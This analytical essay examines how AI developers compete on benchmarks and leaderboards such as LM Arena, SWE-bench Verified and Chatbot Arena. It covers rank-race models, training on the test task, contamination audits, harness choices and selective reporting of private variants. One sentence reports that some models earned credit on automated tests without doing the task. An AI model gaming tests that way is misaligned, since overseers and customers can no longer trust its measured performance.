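Comparative advantage has the opposite effect. In the worked example, two developers compete on two equally weighted abilities, coding and writing. Investing x in coding gives developer i a coding level of aᵢ log(1 + x), and investing x in writing gives it a writing level of bᵢ log(1 + x). Developer 1 is better at building coding ability (a₁ = 1, b₁ = 1/4), and developer 2 is better at building writing ability (a₂ = 1/4, b₂ = 1). Each unit of investment costs 1/18. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

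Raman and colleagues state that complete specialisation is an equilibrium here. Developer 1 invests 1 in coding and nothing in writing, and Developer 2 does the reverse. We can check this by asking whether Developer 1 would gain from changing its investments.

Its coding level is log 2 and its rival's is 0, so it wins a coding comparison with probability σ(log 2) = 2/3. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 at this point. In writing, Developer 1 trails by log 2 and wins with probability 1/3, so the slope is again 2/9. An extra unit of investment would raise its coding level at a rate of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and its writing level at a rate of 1/4. Multiplying weight, slope and rate gives the gain in win rate:

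- coding: 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18
- writing: 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36

The gain from investing in coding equals the cost, 1/18, so Developer 1 has no reason to invest more or less in it. The gain from investing in writing is only half the cost, so Developer 1 does best to invest nothing in it. Larger changes wouldn't help either, because the returns diminish. The same calculation applies to Developer 2, with the abilities swapped.

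In general, an equilibrium with investments s₁ and s₂ in the two specialities requires a₁b₂/(a₂b₁) ≥ (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂). In this example, the left side is 16 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds. With these investments, the developers would stay specialised until their weaker abilities became half as productive as their stronger ones.

If all four production numbers are 1, the developers are identical. Their levels are then equal and the slope of σ is 1/4, so the gain from investing in either ability is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/(1 + x), which equals 1/18 when x is 1.25. Each developer invests 2.5 in total, compared with 1 under specialisation, and still wins half of its comparisons. Users get some benefit from the extra spending, because either developer gives them a level of 0.81 on both abilities, while each specialist reached only 0.69 on one.

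Developers can also end up with similar profiles even when their production functions are very different. In another example, Raman and colleagues gave one ability 65% of the weight. The two developers spent their money on entirely different inputs, but both used them mainly to improve that ability, and their profiles were nearly identical.

### What happened on LM Arena

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. LM Arena rates models separately in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and eight categories were available throughout. They took each developer's top-rated model and subtracted its overall strength and the category average from its rating in each category. The remainders show where the developer is strong or weak relative to its own general level.

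By this measure, developers had no common profile. The average similarity between two developers was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost the same as the −0.051 the researchers got by shuffling developers at random within each category. Some developers did resemble one another. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long exchanges and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in following instructions.

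Some strengths also lasted. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were on the same side of zero in every quarter. If quarters were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such combination over about ten quarters. They aren't independent, because a developer's top model often stays the same from one quarter to the next. The differences between categories grew at first and then shrank.

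Developers also improved most where they had been furthest behind. The researchers examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers got a new top model. For every additional 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an additional 4.8 points on average. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Chance errors in the ratings can create a similar pattern, because if a model's rating is too low by chance, both its gap to the best rival and its successor's improvement look larger. Using raw votes from 2025, the researchers estimated that such errors would account for about 1 point of improvement per 10 points of gap, compared with the 4.8 observed.

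We would expect this pattern if developers watched their rivals and worked on their own weaknesses, but also if weak abilities were easier to improve, for instance because others had already found the methods. The data can't separate these explanations, and Raman and colleagues say that their results don't show that evaluation caused the convergence.

The top of the ranking became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth by 66%. A longer list of models could explain part of this, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4. Reiter recounts that large developers tested several variants on the site and published only the best result, so the ratings may not be fully reliable.

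The data are consistent with developers competing for the same users without building interchangeable models. They are weaker evidence about races for prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, because LM Arena's categories are broad and a company that improves its coding rating there may have worked on coding in general.

### Why the race may not settle

In Raman and colleagues' model, a small gain in ability brings a small gain in win rate, but on leaderboards a tenth of a point can often decide which company gets to announce a record. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this competition for rank. Each developer has an AI model of a certain underlying quality and can pay for extra training that raises the model's benchmark score without improving that quality. The developer's utility is the reward for its rank minus the cost of this training.

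Suppose first place on a benchmark is worth $10 million to a developer and second place $4 million. Developer A has the better model, but if neither developer trains for the benchmark, developer B can take the lead by spending $2 million on benchmark training. B does so because first place is worth $6 million more than second. A then trains enough to retake the lead, and B responds with more training. Eventually, leading would cost B more than the extra $6 million, so B gives up. A can then stop too, since its model leads without extra training. But once A stops, B can again take the lead for $2 million.

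Chen and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If at least one developer can overtake the one directly above it for less than the difference in reward, no combination of efforts is stable. The theorem implies that large differences in reward between ranks cause the instability, because they make overtaking worthwhile, although some passages in the paper attribute it to differences that are too small. If overtaking costs at least as much as it gains at every rank, nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking reflects quality. In this model, a leaderboard may never settle, with developers repeatedly spending money on small advantages, but it never settles into a wrong order.

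Developers can overtake each other most easily when scores are close together. Chen and colleagues point out that this is the case on saturated benchmarks, and also on very hard new ones where all the models do badly, such as Humanity's Last Exam in its early days. The low scores that help a new benchmark become popular may therefore also encourage developers to tune their models for it.

They propose tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same additional training on the benchmark's type of task before scoring it. Further training then brings much smaller gains, so a rival's private preparation matters less. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning by the evaluator, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of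 two models. After every model had received 3,000 steps of tuning, changing the order would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

The larger number is extrapolated from fitted curves, since nobody trained a model for that long on Winogrande. The experiment also used only one family of models, with model size as a proxy for quality. Tune-before-test requires suitable training data, but many current benchmarks provide only test questions. The evaluator must also be able to train the models, so companies with closed models would have to allow this.

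### Whether customers correct the problem

A model that only does well on tests will disappoint the customers who pay to use it. If they switch to a rival, neglecting unreported abilities becomes expensive. A sensible developer would anticipate this and keep private evaluations of what its customers need. This is the case in the two-developer example where neglect costs $30 million and both developers split their effort.

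The OpenRouter data give this argument some support. Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of models in use, which equals 4 if four models have equal shares of the traffic and falls towards 1 if one model dominates. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models grew by a factor of 2.4, and the effective number of developers by a factor of 2.7. If customers only followed the top of a ranking, their use should have remained concentrated on a few models. They seem to choose for other reasons as well, perhaps because some models suit their tasks better or are cheaper.

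But spreading out is different from leaving a disappointing model. To test the argument directly, researchers would need to find models whose benchmark scores overstated their usefulness and see whether customers abandoned them. Raman and colleagues compared usage with LM Arena ratings, which come from users' votes, so their data can't show how customers react to a model tuned for a coding or mathematics benchmark. OpenRouter also handles only part of AI usage, and some of its traffic goes through software that picks a model automatically. Its customers can switch between models easily, so any correction should be stronger there than among companies that built their products around one supplier.

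Timing also weakens the argument. A developer publishes its benchmark scores on the day of release, but customers may need weeks to discover a model's weaknesses. When releases are as close together as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, a developer can benefit from a high score and have a new model ready before many customers have left.

Private evaluations help only if managers act on them when they conflict with a public score. Developers certainly run tests that they don't design for publicity, and OpenAI checked its own result for Astra with a second set of software flaws. Still, Sutskever told Patel in late 2025 that models' scores didn't match their performance in real use, and that researchers didn't yet understand why. That was one person's impression, but it suggests that neither customers nor private tests had closed the gap by then.

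Customers probably limit developers' neglect most when failures are obvious, such as when a coding assistant writes a program that doesn't run. They are less likely to notice a wrong answer to a legal or medical question, because they often ask such questions when they don't know the answer.

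## How can a developer raise its score on a chosen benchmark?

A developer can improve the model, prepare the model for the particular test, or change how the test is run and which results are reported. Improving the model also helps it on other tasks, while selecting favorable results raises only the reported score. Most preparation falls somewhere between the two, and a published score doesn't show how much each method contributed.

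### Better general training

The most expensive method is to train a better model. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Using more compute at this stage raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examined this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), using 56 open-weight models tested on MMLU and on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

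The smallest models did no better than guessing. Above a threshold, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the computing doubled. If one doubling adds 5 points, the next 5 require four times the original computing. The gain should carry over to many other tests, because the developer hasn't aimed the training at any particular one, but adding computing is a slow and expensive way to overtake a rival on one benchmark.

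### Practice environments

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. To train a model to fix bugs, for example, a developer takes a copy of a software project from just before someone fixed a known bug. The developer gives the model a description of the bug and tools for editing and running code. The model makes, say, 64 separate attempts. A program then runs the project's tests on each attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make the approaches that passed more likely.

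The files, tools and rules of such a task make up its environment. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same result, so several of these people wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed. Once about 70% succeed, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

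RL environments typically cost $200 to $2,000 per task, and a realistic copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the large developers outsource much of the work of building environments because copying existing websites is slow.

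Training on a task costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* put the cost at $480 per task in one training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. It also assumed that the developer would use the task in five runs, for a total of $2,400. Mechanize made this estimate to argue that developers should spend more on tasks, but costs of this size still give developers a reason to choose their tasks carefully.

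Prominent benchmarks influence that choice. Barber and Denain describe coding environments with tasks similar to those in SWE-bench Verified, and report that Prime Intellect, a company that offers bounties for new environments, has asked for some based on prominent benchmarks. One founder said that coding environments were becoming more realistic, with the project-management software and code editors that programmers use at work. These interviews show that there is a market for practice material resembling the tests, but not how much of any model's score comes from it. Sellers often don't know how their customers use what they buy.

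*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what this kind of practice can achieve. The researchers used AI agents to build 1,535 environments for command-line work, with the same components as the tasks in Terminal-Bench. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt every task twice, kept 2,852 records of its work, and trained Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate them. This is supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but developers use environments for both.

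| Benchmark | Before practice (%) | After practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench (service tasks) | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 97.3 |

Of these six benchmarks, the model improved most on Terminal-Bench, the one its practice tasks resembled. But it also gained 11.7 points on business workflows and 11.3 on service tasks, so it must have learned something more general than how to pass Terminal-Bench. Some of these gains may come from copying a stronger model. Zou and colleagues also used the same harness to record the practice tasks and run Terminal-Bench, so familiarity with the harness may explain part of the gain there. The improvement on AIME 2025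 amounts to two questions out of 30. The researchers say they screened the practice data for benchmark material before training.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training "training on the test task". For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produced. Choosing data this way lets the benchmark shape the model even if the training data contains no test questions.

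Training on the test task isn't cheating. A model that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. Developers have to teach it to answer, and users want them to. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that such training is not malpractice, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

But a little of this training can change a score a lot. The researchers took models from before November 2023 and trained them briefly on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU. The models' MMLU scores rose by 8.6 points on average. Training on about 600,000 mathematics problems raised GSM8K scores by 22.3 points. This training took very little computing compared with pretraining.

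To find out what models learn from such practice, the researchers changed the format of the tests. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees a question with four lettered answers and picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator calculates how likely it is to continue with each answer and counts the most likely one as its choice. Among models with equal pretraining, those released after November 2023 beat the older ones by 6.8 points in the lettered version but by only 0.8 in the cloze version.

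The same thing happened in reverse on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators normally use the cloze format for both, and in that format the newer models did no better than the older ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points.

Memorised answers can't easily explain this pattern, since they should help in either format. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge. The usual MMLU scores would therefore have misled anyone comparing how much knowledge the models had, even though no developer had broken a rule.

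Most of these models were small, and all are now old. They were also base models, which haven't had the training that produces an assistant, though the researchers found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models. Their proposed remedy works like Chen and colleagues' tune-before-test.

### Contamination

Contamination can happen by accident, so a careful developer searches the training data for the benchmark's text and deletes any it finds. Some benchmark files include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter those files out.

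Such filters are imperfect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark. A benchmark can also influence a model without entering the training data, if the developer tests many versions of the model on it and keeps the one that scores best.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to question the model. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original human fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For cases rated as strong contamination, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

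All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a task's description and its fix from only the task's identifier.

The Opus 4.5 example is less convincing. The model quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word, and OpenAI presented this as recall of the fix. But the fix deleted those lines, which had been in the project's public source code until then. Opus 4.5 could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the software, although it also identified them as the lines that changed.

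Even clear evidence that a model has seen the material doesn't show how many points it gained, because the model might have worked out the fix anyway. OpenAI's best evidence of an effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, for example because the tests required a name that the description never mentioned. If exposure explains all 31, it added 6.2 points on these tasks alone, and it may have helped on others. But in the one example OpenAI published, the model seemed to know the missing name from the release notes of Django, a popular web framework, so an experienced Django programmer might have known it too.

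A model that reproduces nothing may still have been exposed to the benchmark's answers, since other questions might have drawn them out. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This is moderate evidence that SWE-bench Pro is less contaminated. Outsiders can therefore sometimes prove that a model was exposed, but they can hardly ever prove that it wasn't or measure how much exposure changed its score.

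Some models have also earned credit on automated tests without doing the task, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

### A more favourable harness or more computing

A developer can also raise its score without changing the model, by trying harnesses with different instructions, tools and time limits and keeping the combination that scores best.

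Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold (the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. It concluded that the scaffold affects overall performance more than any other choice in setting up the test.

Changing the scaffold can raise a score as much as switching to a newer model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)*, a collection of published results, lists GPT-5 at 65% with a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and at 71.8% with a more elaborate one, OpenHands. The later GPT-5.2 also scored 71.8%, but with mini-SWE-agent.

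Instructions seem to matter less for plain questions. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and the randomness setting on GPQA Diamond, the scores of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much with the settings unchanged.

The company serving the model mattered far more. Several companies offer the same open-weight model over the internet, and for every model Epoch AI tried, the GPQA Diamond score varied from one company to another. In The Decoder's reading of the chart, GLM-4.6, another Chinese open-weight model, scored around 80% with the best services and below 40% with the worst. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI allowed three retries and then counted an error as a wrong answer, which it doesn't do in its regular evaluations, so the spread exaggerates the usual problem. But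 a developer that tests its own model on its own machines and a rival's through a faulty service will make its own look better by comparison, perhaps without noticing.

Leaving out tasks can also change a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full set could be from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

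A developer can also raise a score by using more computing per question, either letting the model reason for longer or letting it answer many times and using the most common answer. xAI used the second method in February 2025 in a chart of AIME 2025 results that showed its Grok 3 models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The chart included Grok 3's scores with 64 attempts per question but left out the corresponding score for o3-mini-high. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025), an article reposted by Kowatek, reports that both Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts. It also recounts that an OpenAI employee called the results misleading and that the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin defended them. Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

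Made-up numbers show how the order can flip. Suppose a test has 100 questions:

- Model A always gets 50 right, gets another 30 right in 60% of attempts, and never gets the other 20.
- Model B always gets 60 right, gets another 28 right in half of its attempts, and never gets the other 12.

With one attempt per question, A averages 50 + 18 = 68 and B averages 60 + 14 = 74. With 64 attempts, if a model's wrong answers vary, its most common answer will almost always be right on the questions it sometimes gets right, so A scores 80 and B scores 88. If A's developer publishes 80 from 64 attempts and B's developer publishes 74 from one, A appears to lead by 6 points. But B leads by 6 points when both models get one attempt and by 8 when both get 64.

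Equal settings don't always produce one clear order. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists two models under three harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | MiniMax-M2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 76.0 | 74.8 |
| OpenHands | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.4 | 70.4 |

Claude scores higher than MiniMax with two of the harnesses and lower with the third. A score near 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance may explain the reversal. Or Claude may make better use than MiniMax of the richer tools in the first two harnesses.

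Evaluators have to decide whether to compare models alone or together with their developers' harnesses. SWE-bench has a separate ranking in which every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, with no special tools. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also uses one harness for every model. This is fairer to the models, but as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, it leaves out the quality of the companies' own harnesses. Customers of a coding assistant get the model and the harness together, so they benefit from a better harness, but someone who uses the same model in other software does not.

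A developer may also announce a score from a version that uses more computing than the one customers get. OpenAI said that o3 solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous record was 2%. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician as saying that Epoch AI had not yet verified the result. After o3's public release, ARC Prize said that every released version used less computing than the one ARC Prize had tested, according to *Nobody's Perfect*.

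Stating the cost next to the score reduces the problem. Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 2026 lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% for $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% for $0.10. A buyer would probably care more about the difference in price than about the 0.6 points. OpenAI similarly reported time per task on OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

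### Reporting only the favourable results

A developer can also raise its published score by reporting only its best result. If a model's score varies between 74% and 80% from run to run, the developer can report 80% for a model that averages perhaps 77%. It can do the same on a leaderboard by submitting many private variants of a model and publishing only the best one. The extra points don't predict how well the model will perform for a customer.

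A developer can also select which scores to show for its rivals. Marie found that companies had copied many of the rival results in their September 2026 tables from other announcements and public leaderboards. He sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score, but he worries that a company may give its own model the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting while showing rivals' older results or results at lower settings. For Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, Google's table listed 75.4%, which it took from Anthropic, while Meta's listed 68.3%. The two runs may have differed, so the gap doesn't show that Meta chose the lower score to look better.

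Selective reporting isn't universal, and some companies publish unflattering comparisons. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a post on a small blog, examined xAI's table for Grok 4.6 and found that a rival had the best score in seven of the ten rows. xAI said it had used the best available score for each rival. The table doesn't show whether xAI left out other benchmarks on which it did even worse.

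### Where acceptable preparation ends

Almost everyone would agree that a developer shouldn't train on the test's answers or hide a bad run. Training on tasks similar to the test's is harder to judge.

A good test should change what people practise. If customers need software that fixes bugs, a benchmark of real bugs is useful when it leads developers to train models on bug fixing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such training with athletes' preparation for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent method. A ban on benchmark practice would be hard to enforce and would mainly hold back the developers who obeyed it.

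People use SWE-bench Verified to judge how well a model programs in general, but its tasks come from only 12 Python projects. The more a developer trains a model on the peculiarities of those tasks, the less useful the score is for predicting how well the model will do on others. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests, though some are better engineered than others. Training a model only to pass the tests does not favour the better-engineered solutions.

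Practising the format can make a score more accurate, even though it seems the least defensible kind of practice. If a model has the knowledge to answer a multiple-choice question but fails because it hasn't been trained to respond with a letter, its score is too low. Comparing it with a model that has had this training can then lead people to conclude wrongly that the second model has more knowledge.

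Changing a test's format or tasks and seeing how much of a gain remains is more useful than asking what the developer intended, because the same training run can serve customers and raise the benchmark score. Much of the improvement from Zou and colleagues' command-line practice carried over to business and service tasks. The newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the lettered answers were removed.

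Training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests can make the ranking misleading, even when the model gets better at that task. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and one of them spends a week training its model on bug fixing. That model is now better at bug fixing, and a customer that wants to use it without further training should choose it. A customer that plans to train the model further on its own software has much less reason to choose it, because the other model might catch up after the same week of training.

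## What happened when developers competed on Chatbot Arena?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors to the site judge the models, so there is no answer key to memorise. A developer can still raise its rating by learning what visitors like, or by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) called the site one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and wrote that billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores.

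### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each such comparison is called a battle. The share of battles a model wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on how strong the model's opponents were. The site first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model a positive number π for its strength, and the probability that model i beats model j is

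P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B in 67% of battles, B beats C in 67%, and A beats C in 80%. The site uses the votes to estimate the strengths, choosing the values that make those votes most probable. It can estimate how often A would beat C even if the two have never been paired, as long as both have been paired with B.

The published ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength:

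P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1507, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the leaderboard. With a 20-point lead, Google's model should win about 53 of 100 battles against Opus 5.5 (1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.529). The lead is tiny but probably real, given margins of error of 10 and 6 points.

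Developers and their supporters treat small leads on Chatbot Arena as important. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites public discussions of leads of 5 to 20 points. A model with a 5-point lead over another would be expected to win 50.7% of battles between them.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating was for an "experimental chat version", which Meta said it had optimised for conversation. The version people could download was a different one.

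The leaderboard's operators responded within days. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, and they changed their policy. They also added the downloadable version to the site, where it entered the ranking in 32nd place.

Meanwhile, there were rumours that Meta had trained Llama 4 on questions from other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality users had reported to services that had not yet set up the models properly. His denial concerned contamination, a separate issue from the two versions of Maverick. Meta had mentioned the second version in its announcement.

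The rating of 1417 may have been accurate for the model that earned it, but it was a poor guide to the model that Meta had released. Most readers of a ranking would assume that the two were the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, at the end of the same month, that the leaderboard's rules did not guarantee this.

### Private tests by a few companies

Singh and colleagues found that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tested on the site. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this stake in the paper. They began investigating the leaderboard in late 2024, when Cohere's model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles.

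The researchers combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The site's operators had removed private models from the data they published, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified the developers of anonymous models by asking each model who had made it.

By this method, they counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, ten from Google and one from the startup Reka. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private models from universities. These numbers are approximate, because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. The data also cover only three months, so they are weak evidence about companies that had no major release coming up.

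Private testing might explain why the top place changed hands so quickly. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and another Google model took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues think a developer could hardly reach the top twice in a week without testing several variants at once. The sequence also resembles Chen and colleagues' model of the contest for rank, in which developers keep overtaking each other and nobody can hold the lead.

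### Unequal access to the visitors' questions

Each battle also gives the developer a question from a real user, which is useful training material. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site's operators decide how often each model appears. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%.

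The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that ran their own models for the site saw every question those models received. A developer whose model ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Chatbot Arena's operators for 20% of the battles involving its model.

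Old questions are helpful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena battles in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that the operators had selected from the site. GPT-4o, rather than human voters, chose the better answer.

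| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak check, though, because it tests knowledge and the training focused on conversation. Comparing the models on users' questions from a different chat service would have shown more clearly how much of the gain was specific to Arena.

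The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement affected 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retirement can distort the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the conditions of the contest stay the same, and on Chatbot Arena they changed. For example, English questions fell from over 80% of the total to nearly 50% in less than two years.

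In a simulation, Singh and colleagues gave four models different strengths on two kinds of question. One model, for example, had a 90% chance of beating another on the first kind but only a 20% chance on the second. Halfway through, the questions shifted towards the second kind. Retiring one of the models at that point changed the final ranking of all four. The researchers chose these probabilities, so the simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not that it badly distorted Chatbot Arena's.

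### What picking the best variant is worth

Little of the evidence on private testing comes from real submissions. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

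The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is what we would expect from chance. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance, and visitors probably did like one version more than the other.

The paper's much larger figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation. The researchers created imaginary variants with an average rating of 1200, simulated their battles and recorded the highest rating. The 100-point figure appears in a summary in the paper, but the main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, even though testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

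We can work out the effect of pure luck. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of s points. The highest of the ten errors is below x·s only if all ten are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x·s. Writing φ for the density of the normal distribution, the average size of the highest error is

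s × ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54 s

The published rating will therefore be about 1.54 s too high on average. The multiple of s is 0.56 for two variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so each additional variant adds less than the one before.

If the margin of error is 20 points, s is about 10. Testing ten equally good variants would then gain a developer about 15 points, and testing 27 would gain it about 20. A gain of this size hardly changes a model's chance of winning a battle, but it can change the model's rank a lot. In the November 2026 ranking, only 19 points separated fifth place from 22nd.

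Real variants can gain more than this because they aren't equally good. Developers often finish with several candidates trained in different ways, and some will suit the site's visitors better than others. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of t points, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the highest of ten will be, on average, 1.54 × √(s² + t²) points above the family's average.

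With s = 10 and t = 20, that is 34.4 points. Luck accounts for 6.9 of them, and the other 27.5 reflect visitors' real preference for the variant. New votes will gradually remove the part due to luck but not the rest. But visitors may prefer the variant for its tone or the length of its answers, which don't necessarily make it more useful for other purposes. Selection can therefore produce a gain specific to the benchmark even if the ratings contain no error.

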